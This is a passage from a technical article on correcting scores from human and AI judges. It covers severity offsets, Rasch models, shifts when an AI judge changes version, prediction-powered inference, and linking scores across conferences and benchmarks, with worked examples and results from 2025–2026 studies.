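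In a simulation with 1,000 papers and five papers per reviewer, the method found 80% of the best tenth despite noisy scores, while plain averages found 39%. The gain nearly disappeared on real data from a university course in which students graded one another's homework. With the teaching assistants' grades taken as the truth, plain averages identified 80.9% of the better half and the new method 82.2%. Three other calibration methods did slightly worse than plain averages. In the simulation, the reviewers' offsets varied more than the papers' quality, but real graders were probably much more alike.

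To check whether a correction helps, an evaluator can hold out some of the scores on the anchor set, estimate the offsets from the rest, and see whether the adjusted scores predict the held-out ones better than the raw scores do.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Least squares treats a judge's severity as a fixed number of points. On a rubric with only five levels this is unrealistic, because a strict judge can't go below 1. The many-facet Rasch model, long used for human examiners, instead describes how likely a judge is to choose one level over the level below it:

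log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = report's quality − judge's severity − criterion's difficulty − threshold for level k

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Suppose a report has quality 1.5, the criterion has average difficulty, which is 0, and the threshold for level 4 is 1. For a judge of average severity, also 0, the right side is 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. For a judge one logit stricter, the right side is −0.5, so a 4 is only 0.6 times as likely as a 3. The same severity changes the average score less for very good or very bad reports, because their scores are already close to the ends of the scale.

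Software searches for the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that best explain all the scores. As with least squares, the sets of items the judges score have to overlap. The model also needs enough scores at every level to locate the thresholds. It is most useful when judges score different reports on different criteria. When every judge scores everything, simple averages usually lead to the same conclusions.

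The standard model, like a single offset, assumes a judge is equally strict with every report and on every criterion. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes the order of scoring makes no difference, and proposes a more flexible version.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows how AI judges can break these assumptions. Nine AI models rated social media comments on a ten-question scale for hate speech. Compared with people, the models set a much higher bar on the questions about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide than on the milder ones, so a single severity figure could not describe each model. The thresholds between answer levels were also out of order on those three questions, which suggests that the five levels were not working as separate steps. The usual remedy is to merge neighboring levels.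 A high agreement statistic (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the violence question) did not reveal the problem.

Adjusting for severity also doesn't make judges' scores accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model separately to human raters' scores and to 17 small open-weight AI judges' scores for 1,600 news summaries. The severity-adjusted quality estimates from the two groups had a correlation of only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers used only the expert raters and the seven largest AI judges.

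### Twelve AI essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) contains the most detailed test of these corrections on AI judges. Twelve AI models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The reference was the score each essay had received from evaluators on essay-marking websites. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but the tests of corrections came later.

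The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not have noticed the 219-point range in their averages. On four sets of English essays, the highest and lowest averages among the 11 judges still available differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

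Sunkavalli then used an anchor set of human-scored essays to estimate each judge's offset, applied the correction to 400 other essays, and calculated the typical error (the square root of the average squared error). The table shows this error averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
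| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Offset and spread | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

An offset estimated from ten essays gave most of the improvement that an offset could give. Correcting the spread of the scores as well may have helped slightly, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Matching the whole distribution, so that a judge's top 10% of scores map onto the humans' top 10% and so on, did worse because 100 essays are too few to estimate that much detail.

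Even the 100-essay offset left roughly 70% of the squared error. Much of the remaining error comes from judges disagreeing with the human scores on particular essays, and some comes from errors in the human scores. For example, with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. These disagreements matter less for the average of many essays, because they partly cancel out.

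An offset also fails if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. The judges seemed to score the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the essays by human score. An essay in the top fifth is often there because a human scored it generously, so any second score will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli could run a fairer check on the English essays by sorting them by one human's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other human's. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets, did not compress it on the third, and stretched it on the fourth. An anchor set therefore needs weak and strong reports as well as average ones.

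Offsets don't carry over well to other settings. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by amounts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English instructions considerably changed how the judges ranked from strictest to most lenient. The evaluator should estimate the offsets again after any change to the rubric or prompt.

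### When a judge changes version

Replacing an AI judge with its successor is effectively a change of judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays, and in all five the scores shifted by more than chance could explain.

| Old and new judge | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
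| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts have no common direction, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so an evaluator can't predict the next one. If a benchmark had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two rounds of testing, essays of the same quality would have scored 133 points lower. Estimating each version's offset from 100 anchor essays removed this false decline on average, leaving a typical error of 6.6 points.

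To detect such a shift, the evaluator can have both versions score the same small anchor set and run a paired test on the differences, as when comparing two agents. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. It needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point shift almost every time. The earlier formula for the number of tasks also gives the size of the anchor set, which is 7.85 times the variance of the differences, divided by the square of the smallest shift that would affect a decision.

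This kind of monitor only works if the evaluator prepares for it. Midway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's, so the analysis of the English essays had to exclude that judge. An evaluator who has kept the anchor reports and the old judge's scores can link the old scale to a new one by having the new judge score the same reports. With AI judges, scoring a report usually costs much less than producing it, so it is often simpler to keep every report and have the new judge score them all, which makes converting between the scales unnecessary.

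## Correcting AI judges with human scores

Neither putting AI judges on one scale nor averaging more of their scores removes an error they all make. If every AI judge on a panel scores an agent's confident, well-formatted reports nine points higher than people would, the average will also be nine points higher.

To estimate an AI judge's systematic error, people can score a sample of the reports it scored. The estimate is the AI's average score on that sample minus the human average, and the analyst can subtract it from the AI's average score for all the reports. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses human scores to measure the systematic error and the much larger number of AI scores to reduce the chance error.

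### Pass/fail verdicts

An AI judge that accepts or rejects reports can make two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of good reports it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad reports it rejects, where a good report is one that people would accept. The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses both to correct the judged pass rate:

true pass rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

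If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 60% of an agent's reports, the true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. With 100 reports, half of them good, the judge would accept 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a total of 60.

The direction of the bias depends on the agent's true pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above it. It also shrinks the gaps between agents, so true rates of 50% and 60% become judged rates of 60% and 66%.

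The denominator, 0.6 here, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad reports equally often. Dividing by J restores the size of the gaps, but it also magnifies chance errors. The variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g] / J²

where p is the judged pass rate on n reports, t is the corrected rate, and people have labeled b bad reports and g good ones.

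Suppose the 60% comes from 300 reports, and people label another 100 random reports by the same agent, finding 50 good and 50 bad. The corrected rate has a standard error of 8.0 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone give the same estimate of 50% with a standard error of 5.0 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the AI judge. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 6.5 points.

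Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human verdicts alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85, even with unlimited AI verdicts and a true pass rate of 50%. None of the seven AI judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

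### Graded scores

For scores from 0 to 100, the usual method is prediction-powered inference:

corrected mean = AI mean on the large set + average of (human score − AI score) on the small set

In a hypothetical example, an AI judge gives an agent's reports a mean score of 72 on 300 tasks. On 50 other tasks of the same kind, people give the agent's reports a mean of 61 and the AI judge gives them 70. The AI judge's scores are therefore 9 points too high on average, and the corrected mean is 72 − 9 = 63.

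The two sets are separate, so their variances add:

variance = variance of AI scores / size of large set + variance of (human − AI) / size of small set

If the AI's scores have a standard deviation of 14 and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 196/300 + 100/50 = 0.65 + 2.00 = 2.65, and the standard error is 1.6 points. The mean of the human scores alone would have a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1, if their standard deviation is 15. The uncorrected AI mean has a standard error of only 0.8, but its 95% interval, from 70.4 to 73.6, is far from 63.

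The drop in standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 depends on the AI and the people mostly agreeing about which reports are better, and their scores have a correlation of 0.76. If the correlation were 0.4, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 16, and the corrected mean would have a standard error of 2.4, which is worse than the 2.1 from the human scores alone.

A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the AI scores a weight w:

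tuned mean = human mean + w × (AI mean on the large set − AI mean on the small set)

This is the ordinary formula when w = 1, and the AI scores have no effect when w = 0. The best weight depends on the correlation and the sizes of the two sets. In the invented case it is about 0.70, which gives a tuned mean of 62.4 and a standard error of 1.5.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human scores:

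effective number = h / (1 − r² × (1 − h/N))

Here h is the number of reports that people scored, N is the total number of reports, and r is the correlation between human and AI scores. In the invented case, combining the 50 human scores with the AI scores estimates the average about as precisely as 100 human scores would alone. More AI scores could raise that 100 to at most 50/(1 − r²), or about 120.

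### Precision and interval coverage

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for pass/fail verdicts and large samples, the tuned estimator is the most precise of the three, followed by ordinary prediction-powered inference and then Rogan-Gladen. The table applies the paper's formulas to the invented pass/fail case with 300 AI verdicts and 100 reports that people also judged.

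| Method (invented pass/fail case) | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered | 5.2 |
| Human verdicts alone | 5.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 4.2 |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair of models, as the human-scored set and the rest as unknown, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. In some comparisons, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

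Even the tuned intervals were no narrower than the 90% interval that 45 human votes alone would give, which is about 25 points wide. The two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, added little information because they agreed poorly with the voters (J between 0.14 and 0.46).

Rogan-Gladen intervals are wide, but when Lee and colleagues simulated the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. The simulations covered 21 true pass rates and used 1,000 AI verdicts and 200 human labels. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate at which the judge's two kinds of mistakes cancel.

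High agreement between an AI judge and people, which researchers often report to justify using uncorrected scores, was a poor safeguard against false positives in Arawjo's simulations. When two systems were equally good, tests on uncorrected ratings produced the most false positives at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge's ratings have little noise to hide a small bias, so the bias becomes statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Corrected tests stayed close to the intended 5%.

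AI scores help less in comparing two agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested corrected comparisons on AgentRewardBench, a set of web agents' attempts that experts had marked as successes or failures. With experts' verdicts on 20 tasks, the tuned 95% intervals contained the true difference 90% of the time, and with 80 tasks, 94% of the time. Intervals from the AI verdicts alone contained it in only 77% of comparisons.

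With 80 tasks, however, the tuned intervals were only 13% narrower than those from the experts' verdicts alone. On SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests replaced the experts, they were 5% narrower. Two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where their results differ. On AgentRewardBench, the typical correlation between AI and expert verdicts was 0.62 for single agents but only 0.46 for differences between agents.

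### Dividing the human scoring effort

The number of human scores usually limits the precision of the corrected mean. In the invented graded case, unlimited AI scores would lower the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.4, while 50 more human-scored reports would lower it to 1.3.

As with AI scores, scoring more reports usually helps more than scoring each one several times. Suppose the human-minus-AI differences have a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from people disagreeing with one another. With 150 human scores, the standard error is 1.1 points if they cover 150 reports once each, and 1.4 points if they cover 50 reports three times each.

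Arawjo recommends human scores for at least 30 items per agent, and his software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. The squared correlation between human and AI scores should be at least 0.4, at which point the human scores combined with the AI scores are as informative as about 1.5 times as many human scores alone. Below 0.2, the AI judge isn't worth using. To compare two agents, people have to score both agents' reports on the same randomly chosen tasks. The correction then uses the difference between the two agents' scores on each task.

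The evaluator also has to finish adjusting the judge's prompt before using these human scores. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt to match them, the judge will agree with human scores better on the reports people scored than on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

Choosing which tasks experts label, instead of sampling them at random, doesn't necessarily narrow the intervals. Li concentrated the expert labels on tasks where the AI judge gave the two agents different verdicts. With 80 tasks, the intervals were slightly wider than tuned intervals from a random sample.

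For Rogan-Gladen, the evaluator can choose how many good and bad reports to include. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten of each and then using this approximate rule:

bad reports / good reports = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

With the judge from the earlier example and a judged pass rate of 60%, 100 labels would cover about 54 bad reports and 46 good ones. At a judged pass rate of 40%, they would cover 72 bad reports and 28 good ones, because mistakes on bad reports then matter more. The evaluator needs reports that people have already classified as good or bad, because choosing them by the AI judge's verdict would distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

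A human-scored set with a deliberately chosen mix of good and bad reports is unsuitable for prediction-powered inference. Suppose 25% of the human-scored reports are good, but 50% of the reports under evaluation are. The example judge would accept 45% of the human-scored set, so the correction would be 25 − 45 = −20 points. Adding this to the judged rate of 60% gives 40% instead of the true 50%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its lower precision.

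That advantage is harder to get with graded scores. Lee and colleagues extend the formula to rating scales by estimating how often the AI gives each rating to reports that people rated at each level. A six-level scale has 36 such rates, and estimating them requires enough human-scored reports at every level. With a random sample of the agent's own reports, the tuned estimator is simpler and more precise.

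### Reusing a correction for another agent

Human scoring is expensive. Measuring a judge's error once and applying the same correction to every agent saves money, but it works only if the judge makes the same errors with all of them.

Suppose the AI judge in the invented graded case gives a second agent's reports a mean of 68. These reports are plainer, and the judge overrates them by only 3 points, so people would give them 65. Subtracting the first agent's 9-point correction gives 59, which puts the second agent 4 points behind the first agent's 63, although people would put it 2 points ahead. Subtracting the same amount from both scores doesn't change the gap between them, so this kind of borrowed correction can't fix a comparison.

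A borrowed Rogan-Gladen correction can magnify a change in the judge's behavior. If the example judge accepts 40% of a new agent's bad reports instead of 30%, a true pass rate of 50% produces a judged rate of 65% instead of 60%. Correcting this with the old specificity of 0.7 gives 58%, because dividing by J turns the 5-point increase into an 8-point error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large this error can become. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a language-model exam with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen according to one judge, Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

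| Method | Mathematics (percentage points) | Biology (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate corrections | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

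In biology, the shared correction made a model that was 4.8 points better look 33 points worse. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting each model's score separately with the tuned estimator put the better model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and the interval narrowly missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. But an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify using the same correction across models. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction turned a virtual tie into a significant lead for Qwen.

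Li found that three AI judges were more likely to accept a failed code change if it came from a stronger agent, which matters for anyone testing successive versions of an agent. The judges read changes by 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, and automated tests showed which changes worked. On the same issues, the judges accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half. The pattern recurred with eight configurations of another coding agent, although on the same 250 issues.

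Upgrades can therefore look better than they are. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its pass rate on the tests by 0.4 points, which is compatible with no change, but two of the judges estimated improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, the judges' estimates of the change were off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the error rates measured on the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points.

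*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes a check for this problem. People score some of the new agent's outputs, and the evaluator tests whether the existing correction predicts the average human score. Three of the four systems tested in the paper passed. If a system fails, the evaluator can estimate a new correction for it or use only human scores. In the invented graded case, a check on 50 reports would have an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch of 4 points, so passing it doesn't rule out smaller ones. Those 50 human scores are also enough to estimate a separate correction for the new agent, which is usually a better use of them.

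Other methods are meant to make one correction work for many agents. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, including answers from models in the judge's own family. This adjustment reduced such errors on tests where judges choose between two answers.

### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human scores as the standard, but people disagree with one another. On AgentRewardBench, two experts gave the same verdict on 89% of the 84 attempts that both marked. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

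Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some remains however carefully people work. One reader may want a market report to recommend a decision, while another wants it to stick to the evidence. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study tasks like this, where more than one rating can be correct, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They point out that prediction-powered inference is also affected by this disagreement when it treats one person's rating as the right answer.

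If the evaluator assigns reports to people at random, disagreement among the raters adds to the standard error of a corrected mean but doesn't bias it. The corrected mean then estimates the average score that people recruited the same way would give the agent's reports under the same instructions. Corrected means from experts and ordinary users may differ, and each can be accurate for its own group. If everyone in a group misses the same false citations, the corrected mean includes that error.

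Pass rates need a more precise definition, because the term can mean either the chance that a random person accepts a random report or the share of reports that most people would accept. If 60% of people would accept each of an agent's reports, the first rate is 60% and the second is 100%. Collecting one verdict per report would give a pass rate of about 60%, which estimates the first. Estimating the second takes several verdicts per report. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three also improved the choice of an AI judge more than any other change they tested.

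The response options can also distort the human standard. A person who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and people may tend to pick a different one than an AI judge does. This difference can't be detected from the answers alone. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option or letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. They also compared five AI judges on rating toxic comments. Under some assumptions about how people had handled unclear comments, choosing a judge by the usual agreement measures led to one that performed 34% worse than the best alternative.

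People differ in severity just as AI judges do, so the number of people scoring matters as well as the number of reports. If one person scored all 50 reports in the invented graded case, and severity varied among people as much as among the judges in the main example, the standard error for people in general would be √(2.65 + 36), or 6.2 points, instead of 1.6. Dividing the same 50 reports among five people would lower the standard error to about 3.1 without any extra scoring.

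## Comparing scores from different venues

Suppose one agent's papers average 5.8 out of 10 at one conference and another agent's papers average 3.35 out of 6 at another. To compare the agents, an analyst has to convert one conference's scores to the other's scale, a step testing specialists call linking. The same problem arises between any two venues, which here include conferences, workshops, review services and benchmarks.

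### What changes from one venue to another

Correcting for strict and lenient judges deals with only part of the difference between two venues.

- The judges differ, even within one conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. These are the extremes of 55 topics. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at this score was 6.2 percentage points.
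- The instructions differ. The AI Scientist is a system that writes machine learning papers, and its developers also built an AI reviewer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, report that this reviewer put three of the system's papers below the acceptance bar when its prompt described a top conference. With a prompt adjusted for a workshop, one of the three passed.
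- The scale differs. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, notes that ICLR reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10 in 2021, but only 1, 3, 6 or 8 in 2020 and only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 from 2022 to 2025.
- The pool of submissions or tasks differs. A score near the top of a weak pool may be below average in a strong one.
- The date differs. In 14 research areas at ICLR, Xu and colleagues estimated the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. Between 2024 and 2026 it fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points, while submissions grew from 7,237 to 18,790.

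### Three linking designs

To link two venues, an analyst needs something that both have in common.

| What the venues share | What the analyst compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or reports | The scores each one received at both venues | The shared work is unchanged and resembles the work to be converted |
| Judges | Each judge's scores at the two venues | A judge is equally strict at both |
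| Agents | Each agent's mean score at both venues | The agents are unchanged, and neither venue's tasks favor particular agents |

The most direct design is to have both venues score the same papers, called the anchor set, because the differences in scores then reflect the judges, instructions and scale together. The judges at the second venue should not know the scores the papers received at the first.

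Judges who score at both venues mainly help to compare the two pools of submissions. If they use the same form at both venues and give one point less on average at venue B, its submissions are probably weaker. If the forms also differ, the analyst can't tell how much of the difference comes from the form.

Benchmarks rarely have tasks in common, so shared agents are often the only way to compare their scores. Suppose two venues each have 30 tasks, two runs per task and one judge, with the variances in the invented example. An agent's mean then has an error variance of 6.53 at each venue, excluding the task difficulty and judge severity that affect all agents there. With one shared agent, the estimated difference between the venues would have a standard error of √(2 × 6.53), or 3.6 points. With ten, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points, provided the venues don't favor different kinds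 of agents.

### A linear link

In an invented example, venues A and B both score the same 40 papers, with the same number of reviewers per paper.

| | Scale | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue A | 1 to 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Venue B | 1 to 10 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

A linear link matches scores that are equally many standard deviations from the average of these anchor papers:

A score = 2.6 + (0.8/1.4) × (B score − 5.1)

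A score of 5.8 at venue B is half a standard deviation above average, so it becomes 2.6 + 0.4 = 3.0 at venue A.

Stretching one score range onto the other doesn't account for how reviewers at each venue use the numbers. If 1 stays 1 and 10 becomes 6, a score of 5.8 becomes 1 + 4.8 × 5/9, or 3.7. The same formula turns the anchor papers' average of 5.1 into 3.3, but reviewers at venue A gave those papers an average of 2.6.

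The link converts scores from one venue's scale to the other's, but it does not predict the score a particular paper would get at the other venue. Part of a paper's above-average score is usually luck, which would not carry over. If the two venues' scores have a correlation of 0.6, papers that scored 5.8 at venue B would average 2.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or about 2.8, at venue A. Individual papers' scores would typically differ from that average by 0.6 points.

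### Linking error

A different 40 anchor papers would have given a slightly different link. When scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of the converted score is approximately

linking error = (A's standard deviation / √n) × √[(1 − r) × (2 + (1 + r) × z²)]

where n is the number of anchor papers, r is the correlation between their scores at the two venues, and z is the distance of the B score from the anchor average in standard deviations. The part without z comes from estimating the two averages, and the part with z from estimating the two standard deviations.

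With a correlation of 0.6, the linking error is 0.12 points for a score of 5.8 (z = 0.5) and 0.23 points for a score of 7.9 (z = 2, or two standard deviations above average). An analyst who doubts that the scores are normally distributed can estimate the error by bootstrapping the anchor papers instead.

Submitting more papers reduces the error from the luck of individual papers but not the linking error, because every converted score relies on the same 40 anchors. Suppose the agent's average of 5.8 at venue B has a standard error of 0.20, which is 0.11 on venue A's scale. The other agent averages 3.35 at venue A, also with a standard error of 0.11. The gap of 0.35 points between them exceeds the significance threshold of 0.31 if linking error is ignored, but including linking error raises the threshold to 0.39, so the gap is not significant.

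Two agents that both competed at venue B can be compared there directly, with no link at all.

### When percentiles mislead

Percentiles from different venues are comparable only if the pools of submissions are equally strong, for instance because an organiser divided one set of submissions at random between two panels. A percentile such as "better than 55% of submissions" doesn't depend on the scoring scale, but it does depend on the strength of the other submissions.

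The AI Scientist's best-known result shows why scores from different venues are hard to compare. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of the 43 papers reviewed. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If quality followed a bell curve with the same spread at both venues, but the typical workshop submission were one standard deviation weaker, a paper at the 55th percentile of the workshop would be at about the 19th percentile of the conference. The one standard deviation is made up for this example, and the real gap can't be calculated from acceptance rates, because they also depend on how many papers each venue has room for. The developers reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none met the standard of the main conference.

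Percentiles also don't show progress that all agents share. If every agent on a benchmark improves by the same amount, their percentiles stay the same. Equal differences in percentile can also reflect unequal improvements. On a bell curve, moving from the 94th to the 99th percentile takes about six times as large an improvement as moving from the 50th to the 55th, so an average of percentiles can be a poor summary of an agent's work.

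### How repeatable a venue's decisions are

Even a perfect link between two venues' scores can't make a score more reliable than it was at the venue that gave it. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured the reliability of its own reviewing by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

The two committees in the 2014 experiment reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

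*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result for 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted the same number at random. The 23.0% counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%. If one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 15% if the first rejected it.

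Some of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline decision by one committee as consistent with either decision by the other, disagreement fell to 16.0%. The committees agreed less on which papers to select for talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the variation in the 2014 scores came from. They split each score into the same three parts as the least-squares model.

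| Source of variation in a single review score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that all reviewers see | 1.28 | 46% |
| Reviewer's offset | 0.24 | 9% |
| Reviewer's own opinion of the paper | 1.27 | 46% |

Once the offsets are removed, about half of the remaining variation in a reviewer's scores is personal opinion. This estimate also includes any change that would occur if a reviewer scored the same paper again, because no reviewer scored a paper twice.

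These variances probably overstate how consistent committees are. With three reviewers per paper and the offsets removed, they imply a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between two committees' average scores, but the observed correlation was 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence compare 0.55 with 0.50, but 0.50 is the figure for two single reviewers.) One likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and move closer together, and the model treats their agreement as quality that everyone can see.

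Huang found the same kind of error when estimating repeatability from ICLR's public reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, without duplicate committees. Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, and simulated pairs of committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. There was no clear trend over the nine years. When checked against NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, the method gave 21.9% disagreement instead of the measured 26.6%, so the true disagreement at ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated.

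A broader dataset gives a similar result. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer's score put one paper above another, a second pair of scores agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2014 variances imply about 65%.

A single acceptance is thus weak evidence about an agent, but an average over many papers can still be informative. Suppose an agent's papers vary in quality as much as NeurIPS submissions do, and three new reviewers score each one. With the 2014 variances, the average score has a standard error of 0.77 points on the ten-point scale for three papers and 0.30 for 20 papers. Unlimited reviewers for the same three papers would only lower the standard error from 0.77 to 0.65.

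The workshop accepted one of The AI Scientist's three submissions. The 95% Wilson interval for its acceptance rate is 6% to 79%, which includes the workshop's overall rate of 70%. The three papers were also hand-picked from 37 drafts, so the rate for unselected papers could be lower.

### An AI reviewer compared with human committees

Yamada and colleagues conclude that their AI reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. They base this on comparing its decisions on ICLR papers with the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021.

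| | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | AI reviewer (ICLR 2017–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers accepted by the conference or first committee | 27% | 35% |
| Share of those papers it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers it also rejected | 83% | 55% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the second and third rows. It is similar for the human committee and the AI reviewer, but they made different kinds of errors. The committee missed half of the accepted papers, while the AI reviewer let through nearly half of the rejected ones. Rejecting every ICLR paper would have matched the AI reviewer's plain accuracy of 65%.

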